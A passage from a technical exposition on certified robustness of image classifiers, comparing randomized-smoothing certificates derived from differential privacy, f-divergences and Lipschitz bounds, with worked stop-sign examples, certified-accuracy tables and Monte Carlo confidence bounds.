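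The developer can choose T after training and compute certified accuracy for several values. At T = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy. The deployed system needs fewer noisy runs because it does not have to compute a certificate for each new image. But the lower limit applies to the test images, and it predicts performance on new images only as well as ordinary test accuracy does.

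## Choosing the privacy accounting: how much radius the same noise buys

A trained network and its noise determine the smoothed classifier, so every image has a true robust radius, the distance to the nearest perturbation that changes its label. This distance is too hard to compute for a large network, and a certificate gives only a lower bound on it. How close the bound is to the true radius depends on the privacy accounting, meaning how the analysis describes the effect of the noise and applies that description to the scores. For the stop-sign image with expected scores of 0.9 and 0.1, better accounting raises the certified radius from 1.10b to 1.61b with Laplace noise and from 0.39σ to 1.28σ with Gaussian noise, without changing the network, the noise or the scores.

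### Getting more from pure privacy

The same privacy guarantee certifies a larger radius if we use the fact that the two scores add up to 1, which was left out of the previous section's condition. We apply the privacy inequality to the complement of the top label, which here is "yield sign". With δ = 0, its score on any neighbouring image is at most 0.1 · e^ε, so the score of "stop sign" is at least 1 − 0.1 · e^ε. The label cannot change while this lower bound is above 0.5, which holds when ε is below ln 5, or about 1.61. Laplace noise of scale b in the pixels gives ε = r/b for a perturbation of 1-norm r, so the certified radius is about 1.61b.

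No larger radius can be proved from these two scores alone. Suppose a network uses only the first pixel and returns "yield sign" whenever the noisy value is above a fixed threshold, 1.61b above the pixel's value in this image. Laplace noise exceeds 1.61b with probability ½ · e^(−1.61), or 0.1, so the expected scores are 0.9 and 0.1. If an attacker raises the pixel by 1.61b, the noisy value is above the threshold half the time and the two labels tie.

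Teng and colleagues published a 1-norm certificate for Laplace noise in 2020 that is exact for two labels, and it also gives 1.61b here.

With more than two labels, let p₁ be the top score and p₂ the runner-up's. The top score is at least 1 − (1 − p₁) · e^ε and the runner-up's is at most p₂ · e^ε, which gives

certified radius = b · ln(1/(1 − p₁ + p₂))

| Expected scores | Earlier condition | Using the complement |
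|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.30b | 3.91b |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.10b | 1.61b |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10b | 0.11b |
| 0.5, and 0.1 for each of five other labels | 0.80b | 0.51b |

The complement does worse in the last row because it contains half the total score, and the bound allows all of that half to grow by a factor of e^ε. Both radii are valid, so an operator can compute both and use the larger.

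### Gaussian noise with one pair of parameters

For Gaussian noise, the previous section fixed δ at 0.05 and found a radius of 0.39σ. An operator can instead choose the best δ for each image. An appendix to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, works out the result. For each ε, the robustness condition allows any δ below (p₁ − e^(2ε) · p₂)/(1 + e^ε). Putting this limit into the classical noise formula gives

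certified radius = max over ε of σε / √(2 ln(1.25 · (1 + e^ε)/(p₁ − e^(2ε) · p₂)))

where ε is at most 1 and small enough to keep p₁ − e^(2ε) · p₂ positive. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.390σ, at ε of about 0.94 and δ of about 0.069. With δ = 0.05 the radius was 0.386σ, so tuning δ gains almost nothing.

### Rényi divergence

Li and colleagues obtained a much larger radius in 2018 by measuring the effect of the noise with the Rényi divergence, introduced in the section on neighbours. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) restates the argument, which compares two quantities.

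The first is how far apart an attacker can push the distributions of the noisy images. If the perturbation has 2-norm r, the divergence of order λ between the two Gaussian distributions is λr²/(2σ²). The classifier only post-processes the noisy image, so the divergence between the two distributions of labels cannot be larger.

The second is how far the distribution of labels has to move before the prediction can change. With two labels, it has to go from Q = (0.9, 0.1) to P = (0.5, 0.5). In the notation of the earlier section, the divergence of order 1.5 is about 0.80.

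The prediction is therefore safe while 0.75 · r²/σ² is below 0.80, which gives a radius of 1.03σ. Other orders do no better to two decimal places. For any number of labels, the formula is

r² < max over λ > 1 of −(2σ²/λ) · ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 · (½(p₁^(1−λ) + p₂^(1−λ)))^(1/(1−λ)))

Cohen and colleagues' appendix misprints the formula's last exponent as 1 − λ, so implementations should use the version from Zheng and colleagues.

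The improvement disappears if the operator first converts the Rényi guarantee into an ordinary (ε,δ) pair. Zheng and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise with ρ = r²/(2σ²) satisfies PixelDP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). Using this pair in the earlier robustness condition gives a radius of only 0.38σ, even with the best δ. In *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) describe such conversions as lossy.

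### The exact radius for Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the top two scores can guarantee:

certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the inverses are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 1.28σ, more than three times the PixelDP radius of 0.39σ. The formula holds for any network, provided each noisy run outputs a single label, so that p₁ and p₂ are probabilities of labels.

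To prove the two-label case, we look for the worst possible network that returns "stop sign" on 90% of noisy copies of x, since that is all we know about ours. Fix a perturbation of 2-norm r, and let s be the distance of a noisy image from x along that perturbation.

1. On the original image, s has the distribution N(0, σ²). On the perturbed image it has the distribution N(r, σ²). In every direction at right angles to the perturbation, the noise looks the same in both cases.
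2. The perturbation therefore multiplies the probability density of a noisy image by e^((rs − r²/2)/σ²), which depends only on s and grows with it.
3. The worst network returns "yield sign" on the noisy images whose density grows the most. These are the 10% with the largest s, and they lie beyond s = 1.28σ.
4. Any other network that returns "yield sign" on 10% of noisy copies has to give up some images beyond 1.28σ and take equally probable ones below it. The perturbation raises the probability of the new ones by a smaller factor, so "yield sign" gains less.
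5. Under attack, the worst network still returns "stop sign" with probability Φ(1.28 − r/σ). This is above one half exactly when r is below 1.28σ.

For example, a perturbation of size σ leaves "stop sign" with a probability of at least Φ(0.28), or 0.61.

Step 4 is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to decide which of two distributions produced an observation. With more labels, the same argument shows that the top label scores at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) and the runner-up at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). These bounds are equal when r is the radius in the formula. An image that scores 0.5 for one label and 0.1 for each of five others has a radius of 0.64σ.

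The worst network in the proof is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation and 1.28σ from the image. Its scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and a perturbation slightly longer than 1.28σ in that direction changes its label. Such a network exists for every direction, so no certificate based only on these scores can cover any perturbation larger than 1.28σ.

### What the scores leave out

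For two-label linear classifiers, the exact certificate equals the true robust radius. Smoothing leaves the labels of such a classifier unchanged, so an input's distance to the boundary is the same for every σ. Adding noise therefore does not automatically add robustness. If σ doubles, the score of 0.9 falls to 0.74, and the formula gives the same radius as before.

Other networks can be far more robust than their certificates. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input value of 0 and noise of σ = 1. The network returns "yield sign" when the noisy value is between −0.66 and 0.66, and "stop sign" otherwise. The score of "stop sign" is then about 0.51, which gives a certified radius of only about 0.025. But no perturbation of any size changes the label. The noisy value is most likely to fall in the "yield sign" interval when the input is at its centre, so moving the input in either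 direction lowers the score of "yield sign", which is already below one half.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) separates these two kinds of shortfall. It defines a "perfect" certificate as the best possible bound for the actual network, and a noise-based certificate as the bound for the worst network that responds to the chosen noise in the same way. Better accounting can at most reach the noise-based bound. Going beyond it requires more information about the network, such as its scores under a second noise distribution.

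### Recovering the exact radius from privacy

Cohen and colleagues call the method **randomized smoothing** instead of PixelDP because, as a footnote explains, their "improved analysis does not involve differential privacy". But differential privacy can also give the exact radius, as Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, whose team includes PixelDP's first author, showed in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024). They used a newer form of differential privacy, which *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) had defined directly in terms of hypothesis tests.

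Suppose an observer sees one output of a program and has to guess whether the input was x or its neighbour x′. A false alarm is guessing x′ when the input was x, and a miss is guessing x when it was x′. Let P and Q be the output distributions for x and x′. The **trade-off function** T(P, Q) gives, for each number a between 0 and 1, the lowest miss rate of any test whose false-alarm rate is at most a.

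If P and Q are identical, the observer can only guess at random, and T(a) = 1 − a. The easier it is to tell P from Q, the lower the function. A program is **f-differentially private** if, for all neighbours and every a,

T(M(x), M(x′))(a) ≥ f(a)

Here f is a whole curve, whereas ordinary differential privacy has only the two numbers ε and δ. An (ε,δ) guarantee is the special case

f(a) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · a, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − a)}

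as both Dong and colleagues and *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explain.

For Gaussian noise, the best test is again a threshold along the direction of the perturbation, and the curve is

G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

A program with this guarantee satisfies **Gaussian differential privacy** with parameter μ, which means that telling two neighbours apart is at least as hard as telling N(0,1) from N(μ,1) given one draw. A perturbation of 2-norm r has μ = r/σ if the noise is added to the pixels, and μ = Δ · r/σ if it is added after a layer with sensitivity Δ. Doubling the perturbation doubles μ, and no δ grows with it, unlike in the two-step argument for group privacy.

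Dong and colleagues consider μ up to 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, an observer can get both error rates down to 7%.

Lyu and colleagues derive a certificate from this definition by treating the predicted label as a test of whether the image was perturbed. An observer guesses "perturbed" whenever the program does not return "stop sign". On the original image this happens 10% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 0.1. On the perturbed image, the observer misses the change whenever the program returns "stop sign", so the miss rate is the score of "stop sign" under attack. By the definition of f-differential privacy, that score is at least f(0.1).

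A second observer guesses "perturbed" whenever the program returns "yield sign". The same reasoning limits the score of "yield sign" under attack to at most 1 − f(0.1). In general, the label cannot change if

f(1 − p₁) > 1 − f(p₂)

For Gaussian noise and the stop-sign image, f(0.1) is Φ(1.28 − μ). The condition requires this to be above one half, so μ must be below 1.28 and r below 1.28σ. With general scores, the same steps give Cohen and colleagues' formula. The argument also works for scores between 0 and 1 instead of votes, since a test can be randomized so that the probability of its guess equals the score. Lyu and colleagues returned to the privacy framing mainly for its composition rules, which cover predictors that use the input more than once.

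### Where the first certificate lost its radius

The curve for an (ε,δ) guarantee also explains the Laplace noise results. With δ = 0, f(0.1) is the larger of 1 − 0.1 · e^ε and 0.9 · e^(−ε). The earlier condition used only the second expression, and the complement uses the first.

For Gaussian noise there was a second loss, in the classical noise formula. Dong and colleagues prove that Gaussian differential privacy is equivalent to a whole collection of (ε,δ) guarantees, one for every ε ≥ 0, with

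δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Balle and Wang had already found this exact condition. At the PixelDP radius of 0.39σ and ε = 0.94, the classical formula gives a δ of 0.069, roughly 40 times the exact value of about 0.0016. The table shows the two losses separately for the stop-sign image.

| | Earlier robustness condition | Using the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Classical noise formula | 0.39σ | 0.54σ |
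| Exact δ for every ε | 1.05σ | 1.28σ |

The noise formula reduces the radius more than the robustness condition does, but both must be corrected to get the exact radius. Two-parameter differential privacy can therefore prove everything the hypothesis-testing argument proves, provided the operator may choose the best pair of parameters for each image.

For this image, the best pair is ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27. This δ is too large for a program that protects people's records, but choosing a small δ here, as one would in that setting, reduces the certified radius. With δ fixed at 0.05, the certified radius is only 0.97σ, even using the exact formula and the complement.

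The best (ε, δ) pair also changes with the scores. An image with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 has an exact radius of 2.33σ, but using ε = 0.82 gives only 1.81σ. The trade-off function contains all the pairs, so there is no need to choose one.

### Certificates from f-divergences

Dvijotham and colleagues proposed another general method in 2020, based on f-divergences. Despite the name, these are different from f-differential privacy. For a list of outputs, an f-divergence is

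D_f(P, Q) = Σ_y Q(y) · f(P(y)/Q(y))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 that determines how much each probability ratio counts. The formula gives a single number, whereas the f in f-differential privacy is a curve of error rates.

A certificate of this kind, like the Rényi calculation, first bounds the divergence between the noise centred on the original image and the noise centred on any permitted perturbation of it. It then finds the worst scores that any distribution within that bound could have.

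Ordinary differential privacy fits this pattern too. Schuchardt and colleagues write (ε,δ)-differential privacy as the requirement that the **hockey-stick divergence**, which has f(t) = max(t − e^ε, 0), is at most δ. The radius then depends on which divergence the operator chooses. For the stop-sign image and Gaussian noise, the options compare as follows:

| What the accounting keeps track of | Certified radius |
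|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, the limit of Rényi divergence as λ goes to 1 | 1.01σ |
| Rényi divergence of the best order | 1.03σ |
| Hockey-stick divergence at ε = 0 | 1.05σ |
| Hockey-stick divergence at ε = 0.82 | 1.28σ |
| Trade-off function | 1.28σ |

A single divergence usually loses information because very different pairs of distributions can have the same divergence. Dong and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to show that the trade-off function contains at least as much information as any divergence that post-processing cannot increase. If one pair of distributions is at least as easy to tell apart as another at every false-alarm rate, some post-processing turns the first pair into the second.

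The exact curve is easy to write down for Gaussian noise but can be hard to find for other noise, where a divergence may still be easy to bound. Lyu and colleagues credit Dvijotham and colleagues' method with extending randomized smoothing to more noise distributions and norms, while they themselves aimed to certify predictions that involve several steps.

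## Reading the guarantee as a Lipschitz condition

The first section certified the stop-sign image without any noise: if both scores have Lipschitz constant 1, no perturbation below 0.4 can change the label. Certificates for noisy classifiers have the same form, a lead divided by a rate of change. But three quantities in a noisy classifier can each have a Lipschitz constant, and they are easy to confuse:

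- **The function before the noise**, g. Its constant is the sensitivity Δ.
- **The log-probabilities of the random output.** For a fixed set S of outputs, ln Pr[A(x) ∈ S] is a function of the image x.
- **The expected scores**, E[A_k(x)], which determine the smoothed classifier's label.

The table gives an upper bound on each constant, in the 1-norm for Laplace noise and in the 2-norm for Gaussian noise.

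| Quantity | Laplace noise, scale b | Gaussian noise, standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| Function before the noise | Δ | Δ |
| Log-probabilities | Δ/b | no finite bound |
| Expected scores | Δ/(2b) | 0.40 · Δ/σ |

The sensitivity Δ alone does not measure robustness, because multiplying both g and the noise by 10 makes Δ ten times as large and leaves the other constants unchanged. In the rest of this section, we assume that the noise is added to the pixels, so Δ = 1.

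### Lipschitz privacy

Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, define a randomized program M as **ε-Lipschitz private** if, for all inputs x and z and every set S of outputs,

|ln Pr[M(x) ∈ S] − ln Pr[M(z) ∈ S]| ≤ ε · ‖x − z‖

Without the logarithms, this is Kleinberg and Ligett's inequality from the section on neighbours, so Lipschitz privacy and metric differential privacy are the same definition. Dwork and colleagues had already called their fairness requirement a Lipschitz condition in *Fairness Through Awareness*. The logarithmic form shows that ε is a Lipschitz constant. A program that satisfies the inequality also satisfies PixelDP at every radius L, with parameters ε·L and 0.

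The logarithms also make the condition easy to check with calculus. For additive noise, the check uses the gradient of the output's log-density with respect to the input. Every entry of this gradient must be at most ε in absolute value if perturbations are measured in the 1-norm, and the gradient's 2-norm must be at most ε if they are measured in the 2-norm.

For Laplace noise, the log-density of a noisy image v is −‖v − x‖₁/b plus a constant. Every entry of its gradient is 1/b or −1/b, so ε is 1/b when distance is measured in the 1-norm. In the 2-norm, ε is √n/b for an image with n entries, the same penalty as in the section on building the predictor.

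For Gaussian noise, the gradient is (v − x)/σ², which has no upper limit, so Gaussian noise is not Lipschitz private for any ε.

Some noise is Lipschitz private in the 2-norm, but images would need far too much of it. Koufogiannis and colleagues prove that the most accurate such noise has a density proportional to e^(−ε‖v‖₂). Certifying the stop-sign image to a 2-norm radius of 0.5 through this guarantee takes an ε of 1.61/0.5, or about 3.2 per unit of distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise on each entry would then have a standard deviation of about 17. Gaussian noise certifies the same radius from the same scores with a standard deviation of 0.39.

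Lipschitz privacy is stricter than ordinary differential privacy at a fixed radius. The staircase mechanism adds noise whose density falls in steps. For a single number, it has a smaller mean-squared error than Laplace noise at the same ε. But the log-density jumps at the edge of each step, so some outputs can have a log-ratio of ε even for two almost identical inputs. The staircase mechanism is therefore differentially private but not Lipschitz private. Laplace noise has the smallest mean-squared error, 2/ε², among additive noise that is Lipschitz private and does not depend on the input.

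Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2018) note in *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* that post-processing and composition work as they do for ordinary differential privacy. The guarantee for the noisy pixels therefore also holds for the scores.

### From log-probabilities to expected scores

If A is ε-Lipschitz private, the earlier bound on expected scores holds for every pair of images, with δ = 0 and with ε · ‖x − z‖ in place of ε. Taking logarithms in both directions gives

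|ln E[A_k(x)] − ln E[A_k(z)]| ≤ ε · ‖x − z‖

So the logarithm of every expected score also has Lipschitz constant ε. The slope of an expected score p is therefore at most ε·p per unit of distance. The same argument applied to 1 − A_k gives a second limit of ε·(1 − p). The smaller of the two limits is largest at p = 0.5, so the slope never exceeds ε/2. With Laplace noise of scale 0.1, ε is 10 per unit of 1-norm, so the slope is at most 5 at a score of 0.5 and at most 1 at a score of 0.9.

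### Expected scores under Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise also makes the expected scores Lipschitz, although it does not do so for the log-probabilities. The natural scale here is Φ⁻¹, the **probit** scale, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. As the previous section showed, a perturbation of 2-norm r leaves an expected score of p at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides, and swapping the images for the other direction, gives

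|Φ⁻¹(E[A_k(x)]) − Φ⁻¹(E[A_k(z)])| ≤ ‖x − z‖₂/σ

Every expected score therefore has Lipschitz constant 1/σ on the probit scale, for any network. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) both prove this.

The expected score is p = Φ(u), where u is the score on the probit scale. u changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The slope of Φ is the standard normal density, which peaks at 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, when u = 0. On the ordinary scale, the expected score therefore changes by at most 0.40/σ per unit of distance.

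At σ = 0.25, the largest possible slope is 1.60. The bell curve is lower away from its centre, so the limit on the slope falls to 0.70 at a score of 0.9 and to 0.11 at a score of 0.99. For a perturbation of 2-norm 0.1, the constant slope of 1.60 allows a score of 0.9 to fall to 0.74, but the probit bound allows it to fall only to 0.81.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* also states a simpler lemma with a slope of 0.80/σ. This is twice the necessary value because the proof assumes only that the scores lie between −1 and 1. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the sharper constant.

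### One certificate on several scales

Each of these bounds gives a certificate in the same way. Suppose the top two expected scores, p₁ and p₂, have Lipschitz constant K after conversion to some increasing scale ψ. A perturbation of size r can lower ψ(p₁) by at most K·r and raise ψ(p₂) by at most K·r, so the label cannot change while r is below

(ψ(p₁) − ψ(p₂))/(2K)

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of ten years of Lipschitz-constrained networks, obtain the exact Gaussian radius in this way. For the stop-sign image, the choice of scale has the following effect:

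| Noise | Scale ψ | Constant K | Lead on that scale | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | the score itself | 1/(2b) | 0.80 | 0.80b |
| Laplace | logarithm | 1/b | 2.20 | 1.10b |
| Laplace | Laplace quantile | 1/b | 3.22 | 1.61b |
| Gaussian | the score itself | 0.40/σ | 0.80 | 1.00σ |
| Gaussian | probit | 1/σ | 2.56 | 1.28σ |

The logarithm gives the same radius as the first certificate from Lecuyer and colleagues. For Laplace noise, the Laplace quantile replaces the probit used for Gaussian noise. It equals ln(2p) for a score p up to one half and −ln(2(1 − p)) above that, and it gives the exact radius for two labels.

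The two scales give nearly the same radius when the scores are close. With Gaussian noise and scores of 0.55 and 0.45, both give about 0.13σ. At 0.99 and 0.01, the ordinary scale gives 1.23σ and the probit scale 2.33σ. Two scores can differ by at most 1, so the radius on the ordinary scale cannot exceed about 1.25σ, whereas the probit radius grows without limit as the top score approaches 1. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point to this difference as an advantage of smoothing over certificates that are linear in the score.

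### The implications run one way

Lipschitz privacy implies both PixelDP and Lipschitz expected scores, but PixelDP at one radius does not imply Lipschitz expected scores. Consider a program that returns the scores (0.5, 0.5) on 95% of its calls, whatever the image. On the other 5%, it returns (1, 0) if the first pixel is above 0.5 and (0, 1) otherwise. Changing the image changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 0.05, so the program satisfies PixelDP with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05 for every norm and radius.

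The expected score for "stop sign" is 0.525 when the first pixel is above 0.5 and 0.475 when it is not, so it jumps by δ at the threshold. If the pixel moves from 0.5001 to 0.4999, the label changes and the score falls by 0.05 over a distance of 0.0002. That is a slope of 250, and closer pairs of images give steeper slopes.

An (ε,δ) guarantee at a single radius therefore limits how much an expected score can change within that radius, but not how fast it changes with distance. This program's lead of 0.05 is less than the 2δ that the robustness condition requires, so it gets no certificate.

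Approximate privacy limits the slope if δ shrinks in proportion to the distance. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) considers noise drawn uniformly between −λ and λ for every pixel. Some noisy images can then arise from x but not from a neighbour of x, so no finite ε satisfies the privacy guarantee with δ = 0. But a perturbation of 1-norm r changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most r/(2λ). Every expected score therefore has Lipschitz constant 1/(2λ), although the log-probabilities have no finite Lipschitz constant.

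A scoring function can have Lipschitz scores without being differentially private. Suppose the score for "stop sign" is the value of the first pixel, and the score for "yield sign" is 1 minus that value. Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1 in every p-norm. If the pixel is 0.9, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and no perturbation smaller than 0.4 can change the label.

But the output reveals the pixel exactly, and a program without randomness is private only if it ignores its input. Averaging removes the randomness from a smoothed classifier's scores, so the exact expected scores are not private either, unless they are the same for every image. Differential privacy is thus one way to obtain Lipschitz scores, and a designer who wants only robustness can also build the Lipschitz bound into the network.

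### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Each layer of a Lipschitz-constrained network usually has constant 1 in the 2-norm, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Multiplying the layers' constants can give a very loose bound for ordinary weights, as the section on building the predictor showed. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, avoid much of this looseness because they preserve every distance. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also have constant 1.

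Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- **In the loss.** Parseval networks penalize the squared size of WᵀW − I, which, as noted earlier, makes the weights only approximately orthogonal.
- **In the weights.** The network learns an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts it into an orthogonal one. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has the form [0 a; −a 0], and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. The layer therefore preserves distances whatever value of θ the training produces.
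- **In the optimizer.** Training starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it at every step by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the weights never leave the permitted set.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use the optimizer method. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. So instead of using convolutions, their network shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

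To certify an image, the operator runs the network once and reads off its raw scores, which need not lie between 0 and 1. If the whole vector of scores has constant K in the 2-norm, then

certified radius = (top score − runner-up score)/(√2 · K)

The factor √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount d. The vector then moves by √2 · d while the lead shrinks by 2d. With raw scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and K = 1, the radius is 0.57. It was 0.4 in the first section because each score had its own constant of 1, so both could change by the full amount at once.

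A network can have constant 1 and still give useless certificates if its leads are tiny. Training therefore has to enlarge them, for example by subtracting √2 · K · r from the correct label's score before computing the loss, where r is the desired radius. Brau and colleagues compare a network constrained to have constant 1 with an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's lead was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

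An underestimate of the Lipschitz constant in the formula makes the certificate invalid, while an overestimate only makes the certified radius too small. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects two overestimates from earlier papers, which had given both values as 1. The constant is 1/2 for softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, and 1/4 for the sigmoid function. The power method, a common way to compute a layer's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and too large a radius.

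Errors in certification code are a practical danger. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust to perturbations with a 2-norm of up to 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance.

Lipschitz bounds can also help protect training data. Béthune and colleagues limit how fast the network's output can change with its weights, rather than with the image. This gives a bound, known before training starts, on the gradients that private training has to hide.

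### Certified accuracy and the choice between them

Until recently, Lipschitz-constrained networks were small and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled them to two billion parameters. The table shows their best models on three smaller datasets, with perturbations measured in the 2-norm on a scale from 0 to 1. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
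|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The two CIFAR models were also trained on images from a diffusion model. Without these images, the best CIFAR-10 result at 0.14 was 73.2%, compared with 70.6% for the best earlier network.

On ImageNet, the largest model reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. An earlier network had reached 40.7% using generated images, so the improvement at this radius is small. At a radius of 1, a separately trained model raised certified accuracy from 14.2% to 22.4%, and its accuracy without attack was 41.0%. Smoothing still gives much higher certified accuracy at this radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reported 37% in 2019, with an accuracy of 57% without attack.

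Smoothing is therefore the better choice for large radii on complex images. It is also the natural choice for an existing classifier, especially a transformer, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz-certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A constrained network is preferable when the perturbations are small, the developer can train from scratch, and the system has to answer quickly. It needs one run per image, whereas Hu and colleagues say that certifying a smoothed prediction takes thousands to tens of thousands. They also consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, because its certificates have a small chance of error, typically kept below 0.1%. Deterministic certificates can also be wrong, which weakens their argument. Such a certificate is only as reliable as the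 computed constant, and the GloRo errors did far more damage than a 0.1% failure rate would. LipNeXt itself trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its bound depends on rounding errors staying small.

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both the repeated runs and the special architecture by leaving the classifier unchanged and rejecting suspicious inputs. A small perturbation that changes the label can push an image only slightly past the decision boundary, so the new label's score is only slightly above the next highest. The detector rejects inputs where this gap is small. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack in the tests, but the formal guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them, because the network's true Lipschitz constant is unknown.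 For perturbations with a 2-norm of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images, though this fell to 32.2% when the classifier was adversarially trained.

Smoothing a Lipschitz-constrained network gives a somewhat better bound than either method alone. The expected score under Gaussian noise is steepest when the network's score jumps from 0 to 1, but a score with Lipschitz constant K needs a distance of at least 1/K to rise that far. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) calculates that this lowers the bound on the slope by at most 21%. The reduction is largest when the network and the noise separately give the same bound. At σ = 0.25, this happens for a network with constant 1.60, and the combined bound is 1.26.

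## Estimating the scores by sampling

The certificates so far use exact expected scores, which nobody can compute for a deep network. With noise in the pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 noisy entries to average over, and the layers after the noise are too complicated for a formula. The operator therefore runs the network on random draws of the noise and estimates the average, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. For one image, the procedure is:

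1. Run the network n times, with fresh noise each time.
2. Average each label's score over the runs, or count how often each label came first.
3. Compute confidence bounds, which contain the true expected scores except with a small, chosen probability.
4. Apply the certificate to the lower bound for the top label and the upper bound for the runner-up.

Step 4 is safe because every radius formula gives a smaller radius when the top score falls or the runner-up's rises.

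### Bounds for averages and votes

For averaged scores, Lecuyer and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to lie from its expected value. With K labels and confidence η, all the expected scores lie within

± √( ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n) )

of their averages with probability at least η. The 2K is there because each of the K averages could be too high or too low, and the formula divides the permitted failure probability among these 2K errors.

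With 10 labels, 95% confidence and 300 draws, the margin is √(ln 400/600), or about 0.10. If "stop sign" and "yield sign" average 0.9 and 0.1, the certificate has to use a lower bound of 0.8 and an upper bound of 0.2. The Laplace radius from the original robustness condition then falls from 1.10b to ½ · ln(0.8/0.2) · b, or 0.69b. Halving the margin requires four times as many draws, so a margin of 0.01 requires about 30,000. The number of labels matters much less, since with 1,000 labels the margin at 300 draws is still only 0.13.

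Votes allow a tighter bound, because the number of votes for a label follows a binomial distribution. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, from 1934, is the true probability at which the label would win at least as many votes as observed only 5% of the time. If "stop sign" wins 270 of 300 votes, its lower bound is 0.867, so the runner-up's probability is at most 0.133.

| Method, 300 draws at 95% confidence | Top score at least | Runner-up at most | Laplace radius |
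|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, for comparison | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10b |
| Hoeffding, all 10 labels | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.69b |
| Hoeffding, top label only | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.79b |
| Clopper–Pearson, top label only | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.94b |

Bounding only the top label helps because the calculation has to allow for one error instead of 20. But the operator must then choose that label before looking at the votes used for the bound.

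Even the Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious. It usually fails less often than the operator permits, because vote counts are whole numbers. With 100 draws and a permitted failure probability of 0.001, the bound never exceeds 0.933, even if all the votes agree. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) adds a random number to the calculation so that the bound fails exactly as often as permitted, and proves that no valid bound is tighter. The improvement is largest when the votes are nearly unanimous.

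### Predict and Certify

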